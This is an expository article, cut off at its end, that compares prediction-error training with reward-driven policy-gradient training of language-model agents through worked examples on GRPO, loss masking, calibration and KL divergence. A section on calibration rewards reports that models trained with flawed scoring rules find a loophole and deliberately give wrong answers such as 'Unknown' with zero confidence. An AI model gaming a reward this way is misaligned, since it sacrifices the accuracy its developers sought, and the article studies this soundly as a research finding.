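# Prediction-error learning and reward-driven action learning in the training of AI agents

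## The two training signals in an agent's transcript

An AI agent built on a language model connects the model to tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the output as text before writing again. Developers train such agents with two kinds of signal. One is prediction error, which measures how poorly the model predicted the next piece of an existing text. The other is reward, a number that scores what the model did, often 1 if its work passes a test and 0 if it fails. Both signals adjust the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes.

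Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, reproduce the record of an agent at work in a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A user had lost some edits to a personal website and wanted them back in the main version, `master`. Git, a program that stores successive versions of files, managed the site. Without the model's reasoning and several further attempts, the record runs like this:

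| Part | Text | Written by | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the lost edits and merge them into `master` (paraphrased) | User | Prompt |
| First command | `git cherry-pick -m 1 650dba4` | Model | Action |
| Error message | `error: your local changes would be overwritten by cherry-pick.` | Terminal | Observation |
| Second command | `git commit -m "Merge changes from cherry-pick 650dba4"` | Model | Action |
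| Output | `2 files changed, 19 insertions(+), 17 deletions(-)` | Terminal | Observation |
| Test result | 1.0 | Test program | Reward |

`650dba4` is git's label for the lost edits. The first command tried to copy them into the main version but failed because other unsaved changes were in the way. The agent then put the edits back by hand, and the second command saved them.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Action tokens are the ones the model wrote. Here they make up the two commands and the model's reasoning, since in this set-up it writes an analysis and a plan before each batch of commands. The error message and the final output are made up of observation tokens, which the environment returned. A rollout is one complete attempt, with actions and observations in order.

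The test program ran after the attempt ended, so its result is not part of the text, and the model never read the score. The score also does not depend on how the transcript reads. In another of the published transcripts, the agent had to start a virtual machine and ran out of its 900 seconds while waiting for the machine to boot. The test program found the machine running, with its login prompt reachable, and gave the attempt 1.0.

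### Learning from prediction error

At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The next-token prediction loss, also called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the terminal has printed "your local changes would be" and the next token is "overwritten". The loss there is about 0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Training computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest, and takes a small step that lowers the loss.

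This kind of learning needs no labels, which *Predictive learning*, a chapter of an online neuroscience textbook, calls its key advantage. The correct answers are already in the text, so a model can learn from vast collections of raw writing.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a smaller set of chosen examples, usually demonstrations. For an agent, a demonstration is a finished rollout by a person or another model. If the git transcript were used as a demonstration, SFT would make `git commit` more probable given everything before it. Such data is normally off-policy, meaning that the model being trained did not produce it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, for instance, a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote all the demonstrations.

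### Learning from reward

Reward training treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given context. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) apply the terms of reinforcement learning to text in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the reward comes from a program that checks the result. An agent also has an environment, which inserts its own tokens. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes each observation as a draw from a distribution $P_{\text{env}}$ that depends on the history and the latest action but not on the model's weights.

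A score of 1.0 for the git task does not show which command led to success or include a correct token to copy. Policy-gradient methods therefore learn by trial and error. The model samples rollouts, a program scores them, and the update makes the sampled actions more or less likely according to the score.

The derivation is short, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, gives it in full. The aim is to raise the expected reward over all the rollouts that the policy might produce. The probability of one rollout is a product of two sorts of factor: the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its replies. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms then contribute nothing to the gradient, since no change to the model's weights changes how git behaves. What remains is

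$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ the reward of the rollout, $\theta$ the weights and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ the probability that the policy gave to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The model also has its own probability for each word of the error message, as it does for any text. That probability appears nowhere in this formula.

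Raw rewards make for a noisy update, so in practice trainers subtract a baseline from $R$. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average gradient as it was and reduces the noise. The difference between reward and baseline is the advantage: how much better this rollout did than could be expected. With the advantage $A$ in place of $R$, the two losses look like this:

| | Next-token prediction loss | Policy-gradient loss |
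|---|---|---|
| Formula | $-\sum_{t \in M} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ | $-\sum_{t \in M} A \, \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ |
| Where the tokens come from | Any existing text | The model's own sampling |
| Weight on each token | 1 | $A$, which can be positive, negative or zero |

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $M$ is the set of positions that count toward the loss. The loss mask is the list that specifies $M$. *Selective Rollout* (2026), a paper on agent training, gives the right-hand formula for rollouts, with $M$ restricted to action tokens. The formula assumes on-policy data, that is, rollouts by the current model.

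### GRPO in numbers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the average reward of a group of rollouts on the same task as the baseline. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every action token in the rollout gets the same advantage.

If one of eight attempts at the git task succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +2.47 and −0.35.) If four of the eight succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a success has more weight when successes are rare.

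The failed cherry-pick in the transcript receives the same +2.65 as the commit that finished the job, because nothing in the calculation looks inside the rollout. Comparison across the group does some of the sorting. If all eight rollouts opened with an identical command, its eight weights would add up to 2.65 − 7 × 0.38, which is zero apart from rounding, and the update would fall on the places where the rollouts part ways. (The cancellation is exact only if every token counts equally; the original GRPO formula divides by the length of each rollout, which upsets it a little.)

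If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the policy gets no signal about which actions to prefer. All-failure groups are common on hard tasks. A model that solves a task once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) report in *ECHO* that often fewer than 15% of their Qwen3-8B agent's training rollouts solved the task.

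Clay and colleagues deliberately produced the effect by rewarding models only for writing out one particular film quotation. A model that already did so about 3.5% of the time made no progress for some 40 training steps, then learned the task. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it, and neither did models that the researchers had first fine-tuned to avoid the quotation. The first two models also differ in size, so the fine-tuned models are better evidence that the starting rate matters. The obstacle is specific to all-or-nothing rewards, since Clay and colleagues found that a sufficiently graded reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows.

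Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. The git task counts as solved under pass@8 because one of the same eight attempts succeeded, but its estimated success rate for a single attempt, pass@1, is 12.5%.

Working versions of GRPO add two restraints to the simple formula. The first is clipping, which comes from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The loss uses the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the rollout was sampled. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction (20% in the experiments of Shrivastava and colleagues), the token stops contributing to the gradient. On the first step after sampling, the ratio is exactly 1, so the gradient is the same as the simple formula's. The second restraint is a KL penalty, which increases the loss as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference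 model, usually the model before reward training. *DeepSeekMath* used a KL penalty, but Shrivastava and colleagues left it out by default, and according to Lambert's textbook, many recent training programs for reasoning models switch it off.

### The other "prediction error"

Readers who know some neuroscience may have met prediction error in a different sense. A reward prediction error is the gap between the reward an animal or a program expected and what it got. In temporal-difference learning, the branch of reinforcement learning that gave the idea its mathematical form, it reads

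$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $V$ is a learned forecast of the reward still to come, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later reward (usually 1, meaning no discount, for language models). Suppose such a forecast stood at 0.6 before the failed cherry-pick and at 0.4 once the error message had appeared. The reward prediction error is −0.2. It records that success now looks less likely, and it would be the same −0.2 whether the model had foreseen every word of the message or none of them.

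So this quantity belongs to reward learning, even though the forecast $V$ is learned by prediction. *Predictive learning* uses "prediction error" in the other sense, for errors about what will happen next, and its leading example is language models. The chapter also describes forward models in motor control, which predict the result of a given action. Their counterpart in a terminal agent is next-observation prediction, or world modelling, such as predicting the error message a command will produce.

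PPO trains a value function alongside the policy to predict reward, using a squared-error loss, and computes advantages from it. GRPO has no learned forecast of reward and instead calculates the average reward of a group of finished attempts. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this average as a substitute for the value function that saves the memory needed for a second network, often as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* adds that a value function that is accurate at every token is hard to train when a text receives only a single score at the end. Most of the agent experiments that bear on prediction and reward use GRPO, and in those the only learned predictions are of tokens.

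### The order of training and the default mask

Developers normally train a model on the prediction loss first, using an enormous body of text in pre-training and demonstrations in SFT, and then move to reward training. Lambert's textbook traces this order to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. InstructGPT was trained on instruction examples and then on rewards from a model of human preferences. In *DeepSeekMath*, reward training with GRPO raised the fine-tuned model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The order is not strict. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, went through SFT, reward training, more SFT on filtered samples from the reward-trained model, and reward training again. Current developers' recipes vary further.

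The mask changes between training stages. Pre-training counts every token. SFT for chat models leaves out the user's prompt, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than ask them. Agent training leaves out everything the model did not write, which Wolfe calls a common implementation choice in *Agentic World Models*. In the git transcript, standard SFT and standard GRPO both count the two commands and the reasoning that led to them, and leave out the task, the error message and the final output. A faulty mask is easy to miss, and *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, has a chapter on a masking bug that silently ruins SFT.

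A masked token stays in the model's context. The probability of every later command depends on the error message, so training on the second command also adjusts how the model uses that message. The loss just doesn't include the model's prediction of the message itself. Masking observations excludes a large share of the transcript from the loss. In the 50,000 terminal rollouts that Zhang and colleagues used for SFT, observations made up about 45% of all tokens.

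*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave an early formal statement of the mask for reward training. Its agent uses a search engine, and the loss includes an indicator that equals 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved tokens, under both PPO and GRPO. The paper warns of "unintended learning dynamics" without the mask. Later papers describe more specific problems. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which studies agents that query databases, argues that an unmasked loss would reward memorising the contents of particular tables. *Selective Rollout* reports large spikes in the gradient when the environment returns unexpected text.

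Little measured evidence supports the default. *ZeroSearch* (2025), another paper on search agents, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without masking retrieved text and tested both versions on seven question-answering sets. The average score was 36.07 with masking and 34.53 without. The scores were identical on two sets, and the comparison covers only one model.

The policy-gradient derivation justifies masking the environment's tokens only in the policy-gradient loss. Without the mask, that loss would weight those tokens by the advantage. In a failed attempt at the git task, the error message would get a weight of −0.38, and the update would make a true message less probable. This would contradict the derivation, in which the environment's replies don't contribute to the reward gradient. The objection doesn't apply to the prediction loss, which would give observation tokens a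 positive weight whether the attempt succeeded or failed. In SFT, excluding observations is a convention, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rarely tested. They and Shrivastava and colleagues are among those who have since trained agents on observation tokens as well.

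## Theory: how the two losses differ

The prediction loss and the policy-gradient loss have almost the same formula, but they usually lead a model to behave differently. This difference appears even when the model makes only one choice.

### One choice under both losses

Suppose the agent in the git repository chooses among three commands, each a single token for simplicity, and gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The model computes a raw score for each command, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Training changes the probabilities by changing the logits.

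The update under the prediction loss depends on how often each command follows this context in the training text. In this example, the shares are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A single example raises the logit of the command it contains and lowers the others. Averaged over the data, the update to each logit is $q - p$, where $q$ is the command's share in the text and $p$ is the model's probability for it. The update shrinks as the model's probabilities approach the shares and reaches zero when they match. The loss falls from 1.05 to 0.94, and the remaining loss comes from the unpredictability of the data.

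Now suppose only the second command solves the task and earns a reward of 1. The average reward $\bar r$ is then 0.2, and the average update to each logit is $p\,(r - \bar r)$, where $p$ is the command's probability and $r$ is its reward.

| | Command 1 | Command 2 | Command 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Share in the training text | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average prediction update | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
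| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward update | −0.14 | +0.16 | −0.02 |

The reward update does not stop at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. It continues until the second command has a probability of 1, however rarely people have typed that command. The prediction loss has a distribution to match, and the reward has a score to maximise. (If the text contained only the second command, both would push it towards 1, which is one of the cases where the two losses nearly coincide.)

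Reward also doesn't determine how to divide probability among correct commands, whereas data would. If the second and third commands both solved the task, any mixture of the two would score 1. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the case in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they write that the best policy under a right-or-wrong reward puts all its probability on a single correct rollout, unless the objective includes a term that favours variety. The updates do push the policy towards a single correct command, though. With two working commands, the average update is (−0.21, +0.14, +0.07), so the command that is already ahead gains more. Following these updates in small steps until the first command has dropped to 1% leaves the second at about 92% and the third at 7%. The second command's lead over the third grows from 2:1 to 14:1, even though both earn the same reward.

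### Honest probabilities and right-or-wrong rewards

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against the outcome. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Cross-entropy is proper. For an event with a 60% chance, the expected loss is 0.67 for a forecast of 0.6, 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.98 for a forecast of 0.9, so exaggerating raises the expected loss. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), is also proper.

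Cross-entropy rewards honest probabilities about what text comes next, which is not the same as what is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but show that a calibrated model will still produce falsehoods. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When asked for a date it has no way to know, the model spreads its probability over many dates and sampling picks one, so the user reads a sentence that doesn't show the uncertainty.

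Training with a right-or-wrong reward removes information about how likely the other answers are from a model's probabilities. Suppose a program failed to build, and the three possible causes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A model trained to predict the cause from many such cases learns those probabilities. If it answers by sampling from them, it is right 42% of the time. A model that gets a reward of 1 for naming the true cause does best by always naming the first, which is right 50% of the time. Once it does this, its probabilities no longer show that the second cause was almost as likely.

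Under such a reward, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. The same argument applies when the score is a training reward. If a wrong answer instead loses $L$ points and abstaining still scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

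### Adding a calibration score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the reward for correct answers and add a Brier score. The model reasons, gives an answer and then writes down its confidence $q$, a number from 0 to 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, reporting a confidence $q$ of 0.4 earns 0.16 on average, while reporting a $q$ of 1 earns −0.2. In general, a model that reports its true chance of being right, $p$, earns $p^2$ on average. Giving a answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated but earns 0. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that likelihood as its confidence. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that it also holds for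 other proper scoring rules, as long as they are bounded.

The logarithmic score is unbounded, so a model can again earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. With a 40% chance of being correct, an honest report earns 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models find the loophole. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from HotpotQA, a reading-comprehension set, after removing some of the passages needed for the answers. With a Brier or logarithmic score alone and no reward for correctness, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The mixtures gave these accuracies:

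| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20% | 2% |

Doubling the Brier score makes a deliberately wrong answer the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%, and the harm was greater on the hard questions. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both flawed mixtures did little harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

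Damani and colleagues improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy by using the sound version of the reward. They measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On HotpotQA, the gap was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 with the Brier term, with accuracy of 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On six other question sets, the gap was 0.40 before any reward training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone, and 0.21 with the Brier term, so the improvement only partly carried over. A separate model, trained with cross-entropy to predict whether the first model's answers were right, came close, with gaps of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets. The prediction loss can therefore also provide the missing calibration, but this requires running a second large model.

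Ma and colleagues had less success with the combined reward. It made their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model less accurate than plain GRPO did on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They attribute the drop to conflicting gradients. Under their assumptions, updating an overconfident model in the direction that improves accuracy worsens its calibration. Their method therefore rewards the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately. Over five mathematics sets, it matched plain GRPO and outscored the combined reward by 4.3%. These results are compatible with the proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which identifies the best possible policy, not how training approaches it.

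When the options form a short fixed list, the model's probability for the option it picks can serve as its confidence, so it doesn't need to write one down. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for a correct choice or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to that choice. On average, the resulting update follows the gradient of the Brier score. In the example of the failed build, the average reward for naming a cause would be its true chance minus the model's probability for it, and all three averages would be zero once the probabilities were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. So a policy gradient can also settle on probabilities that match the true chances, which means the guessing comes from the right-or-wrong reward and not from learning by reward in general.

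### Existing text and the model's own attempts

The text used for the prediction loss stays fixed during training, whereas the data in reward training change whenever the model's weights do. Lambert's textbook contrasts this with older algorithms, which learn from a store of past attempts. Fresh rollouts are useful for training an agent because they include the states that its own mistakes produce, such as a repository after a failed cherry-pick. If a demonstrator never makes that mistake, the demonstrations contain no example of how to recover from it.

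Reward training takes more computation, because a model reads an existing text much faster than it writes one of the same length token by token. Each attempt also gives less information than a recorded answer would. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a system that routes messages to departments. Sending a message to one department shows whether that choice was right, but a wrong choice doesn't show which department was correct. Reward training suits cases where only such partial feedback exists. If the right answer is on record, training directly on a proper scoring rule reaches the same optimum as the calibrated reward without sampling noise.

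In the three-command example, the agent tries the first command and fails. With the average reward of 0.2 as the baseline, the update lowers the first logit by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.04 and the third by 0.02. The third logit rises even though its command is useless, because the agent can't tell from a failure which alternative would have worked. Training the agent to predict a text containing the second command would have raised the second logit by 0.8 and lowered the other two.

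Rare actions widen this gap. Suppose the model gave the second command a probability of only 0.001. If the command makes up 40% of the training text, the average prediction update to its logit is about +0.4. The average reward update is only about +0.001, because the model would try the command about once in a thousand attempts, and reward can't reinforce the command until the model tries it. The probability is never exactly zero, so the practical limit is how many attempts a developer can run.

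Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiment showed how slowly a rare behaviour takes hold. They also ran it on Qwen3-8B, which did not produce the target quotation once in 10,000 samples, and reward training left the rate at zero. After they fine-tuned the model on film quotations, a fifth of which were the target, it produced the target 43% of the time, and reward training then raised the rate to 100%. The prediction loss could raise a behaviour that the model had never shown because the examples came from outside the model.

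Partial credit can also overcome the obstacle. On one AIME problem that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 4% of the time, training with a right-or-wrong reward raised the rate to 10%, and training with a reward that gave credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%. This case is idealised because it covers a single problem, and the researchers knew its solution well enough to list the steps worth rewarding.

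### Bits per rollout

Information theory can put an upper limit on what a score teaches. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at that AI company start from the policy-gradient update, which is the advantage times the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. The gradient depends on what the model wrote and how probable it was. It carries no information about what the test program rewards, beyond what earlier training already revealed. All new information about the reward therefore has to pass through one number, the advantage, and cannot exceed that number's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it was beforehand. For a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate $p$, the limit in bits is

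$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy of a binary success reward is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.61 bits at 15% and 0.08 bits at 1%. It is zero when all rollouts fail or all succeed, and GRPO likewise gives such groups zero advantages. A success rate of 15% is realistic, since Shrivastava and colleagues' terminal agent often had a lower one.

The prediction loss supplies a signal at every token. Thinking Machines estimates that language-model data typically has a loss of about 1 bit per token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits early in pre-training and about 3 bits for most of it. At 1 to 3 bits per token, a 10,000-token text provides roughly 10,000 to 30,000 bits, while a rollout of the same length that is scored once provides at most one bit.

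If reward training conveys so little information, a very small set of trainable weights should be enough to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards conveyed at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA version, with 3 million trainable weights, learned as well as a version with all 8 billion weights trained. The result agrees with the bound, but the experiment did not measure how much information the model learned from the rewards. The same result would follow if the weights of a good policy lay close to those of the starting model.

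A bit of information about the reward and a bit about the next token are not equally useful, so the bound does not rank the two losses by usefulness. When the terminal first prints git's label `650dba4`, its seven characters can carry up to 28 bits of surprise for the model, and learning them would help in no other repository. Finding out which of three commands works takes at most 1.6 bits and can change every later rollout. Thinking Machines notes that the figure for prediction measures the information needed to memorise the text, which is more than the information that helps on new text.

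*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, tries to explain why reward training often brings strong gains within ten steps, which would be practically impossible in pre-training. It argues that the few bits from reward all concern success at the task, while most of the many bits from prediction concern incidental wording. As evidence, it notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts, with a loss on every token, works less well than a policy gradient. The explanation is plausible but somewhat overstates the quality of the reward signal. Every action token receives the same score, including the tokens of a failed git cherry-pick in a successful rollout, so a signal that is entirely about the task can still be very noisy. The essay acknowledges this variance in a footnote. It also accepts the main consequence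 of the bound, that reward training works only on a model that is already capable, since a few bits can redirect a model's skills but not teach it a language from scratch.

The bound also covers only what a policy gradient learns about the reward. A rollout includes the terminal's replies, which show how git behaves even if the attempt fails. Thinking Machines points out that an agent trained to predict its observations could learn more from each attempt. The usual set-up masks the terminal's replies out of the loss.

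### Forward and reverse KL

A common summary is that prediction is mode-covering and reward training mode-seeking. A mode is a peak of a distribution, such as one of several usual ways to solve a task. The terms come from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and gives different values in its two directions:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}, \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

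Here $q$ is the target and $p$ the model. The first expression, the forward KL, is the expected prediction loss minus the entropy of the data, which training can't change. In the three-command example, it is the 0.11 by which the loss can still fall. The forward KL becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that occurs in the data, so a model that minimises it has to give some probability to everything that occurs there. The second expression, the reverse KL, averages over the model's own choices. It penalises choices that are rare under the target, but a model can leave out a common one with little penalty.

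The two directions can disagree when the model is unable to match the target. Take a target in which two commands are equally good and a third is nearly always wrong, with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Suppose that the model can take only one of two shapes:

| Model | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

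The forward KL is lower for the broad model, which covers both good commands but often picks the bad one. The reverse KL is lower for the narrow model, which gives one of the good commands almost no probability.

Reward training with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL. Its objective, which Clay and colleagues give in an equivalent form, is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times $D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging shows that the best policy is

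$$p^*_i \propto p_{\text{ref},i}\, e^{r_i/\beta},$$

and that maximising the objective is the same as minimising $D(p\,\|\,p^*)$. With the penalty, then, reward training also has a distribution to match. If the reference model is the original 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and only the second command earns a reward, $\beta = 1$ gives a target of about 0.52, 0.40 and 0.07. At $\beta = 0.1$, the second command gets 99.98%.

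The summary can mislead, as these numbers also show. A model flexible enough to match its target brings the KL divergence to zero in both directions, so the direction doesn't affect where training ends. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy becomes narrow because its target is narrow, and forward KL to the same target would produce the same policy. Without the penalty, there is no reference distribution to cover or seek. The policy then narrows because the reward is the same for every correct answer and the one that is already most probable has a head start.

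Training on prediction preserves only the variety in its data. If every demonstration solves the task with the same command, fine-tuning on them concentrates the model on that command, just as a reward would. Conversely, developers can write a reward that favours varied answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models towards a distribution of answers instead of the single most likely one.

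## Theory: when the two losses become the same

The formulas for the two losses differ only in the weight on each token, which is 1 for prediction and the advantage for reward. With suitable weights and a suitable source of text, the losses coincide. In some cases every update is the same, and in others only the policy that training would end at is the same. Each case depends on a condition that practical training often violates.

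### A constant advantage

If every token of a text has the same positive advantage $c$, the policy-gradient loss is $c$ times the prediction loss. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as multiplying the step size by $c$. A developer could therefore run SFT in reinforcement-learning software by feeding in demonstrations and setting every advantage to 1.

Training with the same weights changes nothing on average if the model wrote the text itself and nobody filtered it. In the three-command example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the model samples the first command 70% of the time, and each of those samples raises that command's logit by 0.3. The other 30% of samples lower it by 0.7. The average change is 0.21 − 0.21 = 0, because the model's probabilities already match its own output. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use this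 fact to show that the linear version of SPIN, an apparently different method, reduces to SFT. SPIN raises the probability of demonstrations and lowers that of the model's own samples. In the linear version, the updates from the model's own samples average to zero, so only the SFT update remains.

GRPO can never produce a constant positive advantage across a group, since equal rewards give advantages of zero.

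### Fine-tuning on successful attempts

In STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022), a model writes out reasoning for a set of problems, trains with the prediction loss on the attempts that reach the right answer, and repeats. This supervised fine-tuning does the same thing as a policy gradient with no baseline and a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Multiplying by the reward removes the failed attempts and leaves the successful ones with the weight they have in supervised fine-tuning.

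In the three-command example, only the second command works. Training on one sample of it changes the logits by (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1). The model samples this command 20% of the time, so the average update is (−0.14, +0.16, −0.02), the same as the reward update from before.

The two losses match only when the samples come from the current model. After the first step on a batch, the remaining samples come from an older version of the model, and methods of this kind usually take many steps before sampling again. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They sampled four answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each of 100,000 mathematics questions, then fine-tuned the model on the roughly 140,000 correct answers without sampling again. Its average score on five mathematics test sets rose from 15.9% to 24.0%, while GRPO, with four fresh answers per question,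 reached 32.0%. Stale samples are one possible reason for the gap, but GRPO also learns from incorrect answers, and the two runs used very different learning rates.

### A demonstration as a reward

SFT on a demonstration $y^*$ can also take the form of a policy gradient. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y^*)}{\pi_\theta(y^*)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

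On the right, the model samples a text $y$ and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The factor $1/\pi_\theta(y)$ then multiplies the update. For a demonstration of the second command, this factor is 1/0.2 = 5. Multiplying the average reward update by 5 gives (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1), which is the SFT update.

The equality holds for any demonstration to which the model gives nonzero probability, but only on average. If a demonstration has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the model would reproduce the whole text about once in $10^{46}$ attempts, so no developer could estimate the right-hand side by sampling. SFT doesn't need to search for the demonstration because it is already in the training data.

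*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, derives the identity one token at a time. It takes the context from the text and treats each choice of the next token as a complete episode. The reward is 1 divided by the token's probability for the true token and 0 for every other token. The wrong tokens become less likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

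Wu, Zhou and colleagues blame the factor $1/\pi$ for SFT's tendency to generalise worse than reward training. They argue that when the model gives a demonstration a low probability, the factor becomes huge and the updates unstable. This overstates the problem, because the factor grows exactly as fast as the matching sample becomes rare. The two cancel, and the update from a single token can raise that token's logit by no more than the step size. SFT does still push hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability.

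Their correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. In the three-command example this turns the SFT update back into the reward update. They trained on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged the scores on five test sets:

| Model | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
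| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |

The derivation only partly explains these gains. Taken literally, it weights each whole demonstration by its probability. Doing this with the smallest model gave a score of 15.8%, no better than before training, because such probabilities are close to zero. The gains come from the token-by-token version, which skips surprising words and strengthens those to which the model already gave a moderate probability.

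DFT's weighting helps when the model already has most of the skill, but hurts when the demonstrations contain something new. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, accuracy was 31.2% before training, 36.6% after SFT and 30.1% after DFT. DFT shares reward training's weakness with rare actions. It gives a token with a probability of 0.001 a thousandth of its former weight, so the model learns very little from a fact it doesn't already know.

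### A KL penalty as a Bayesian update

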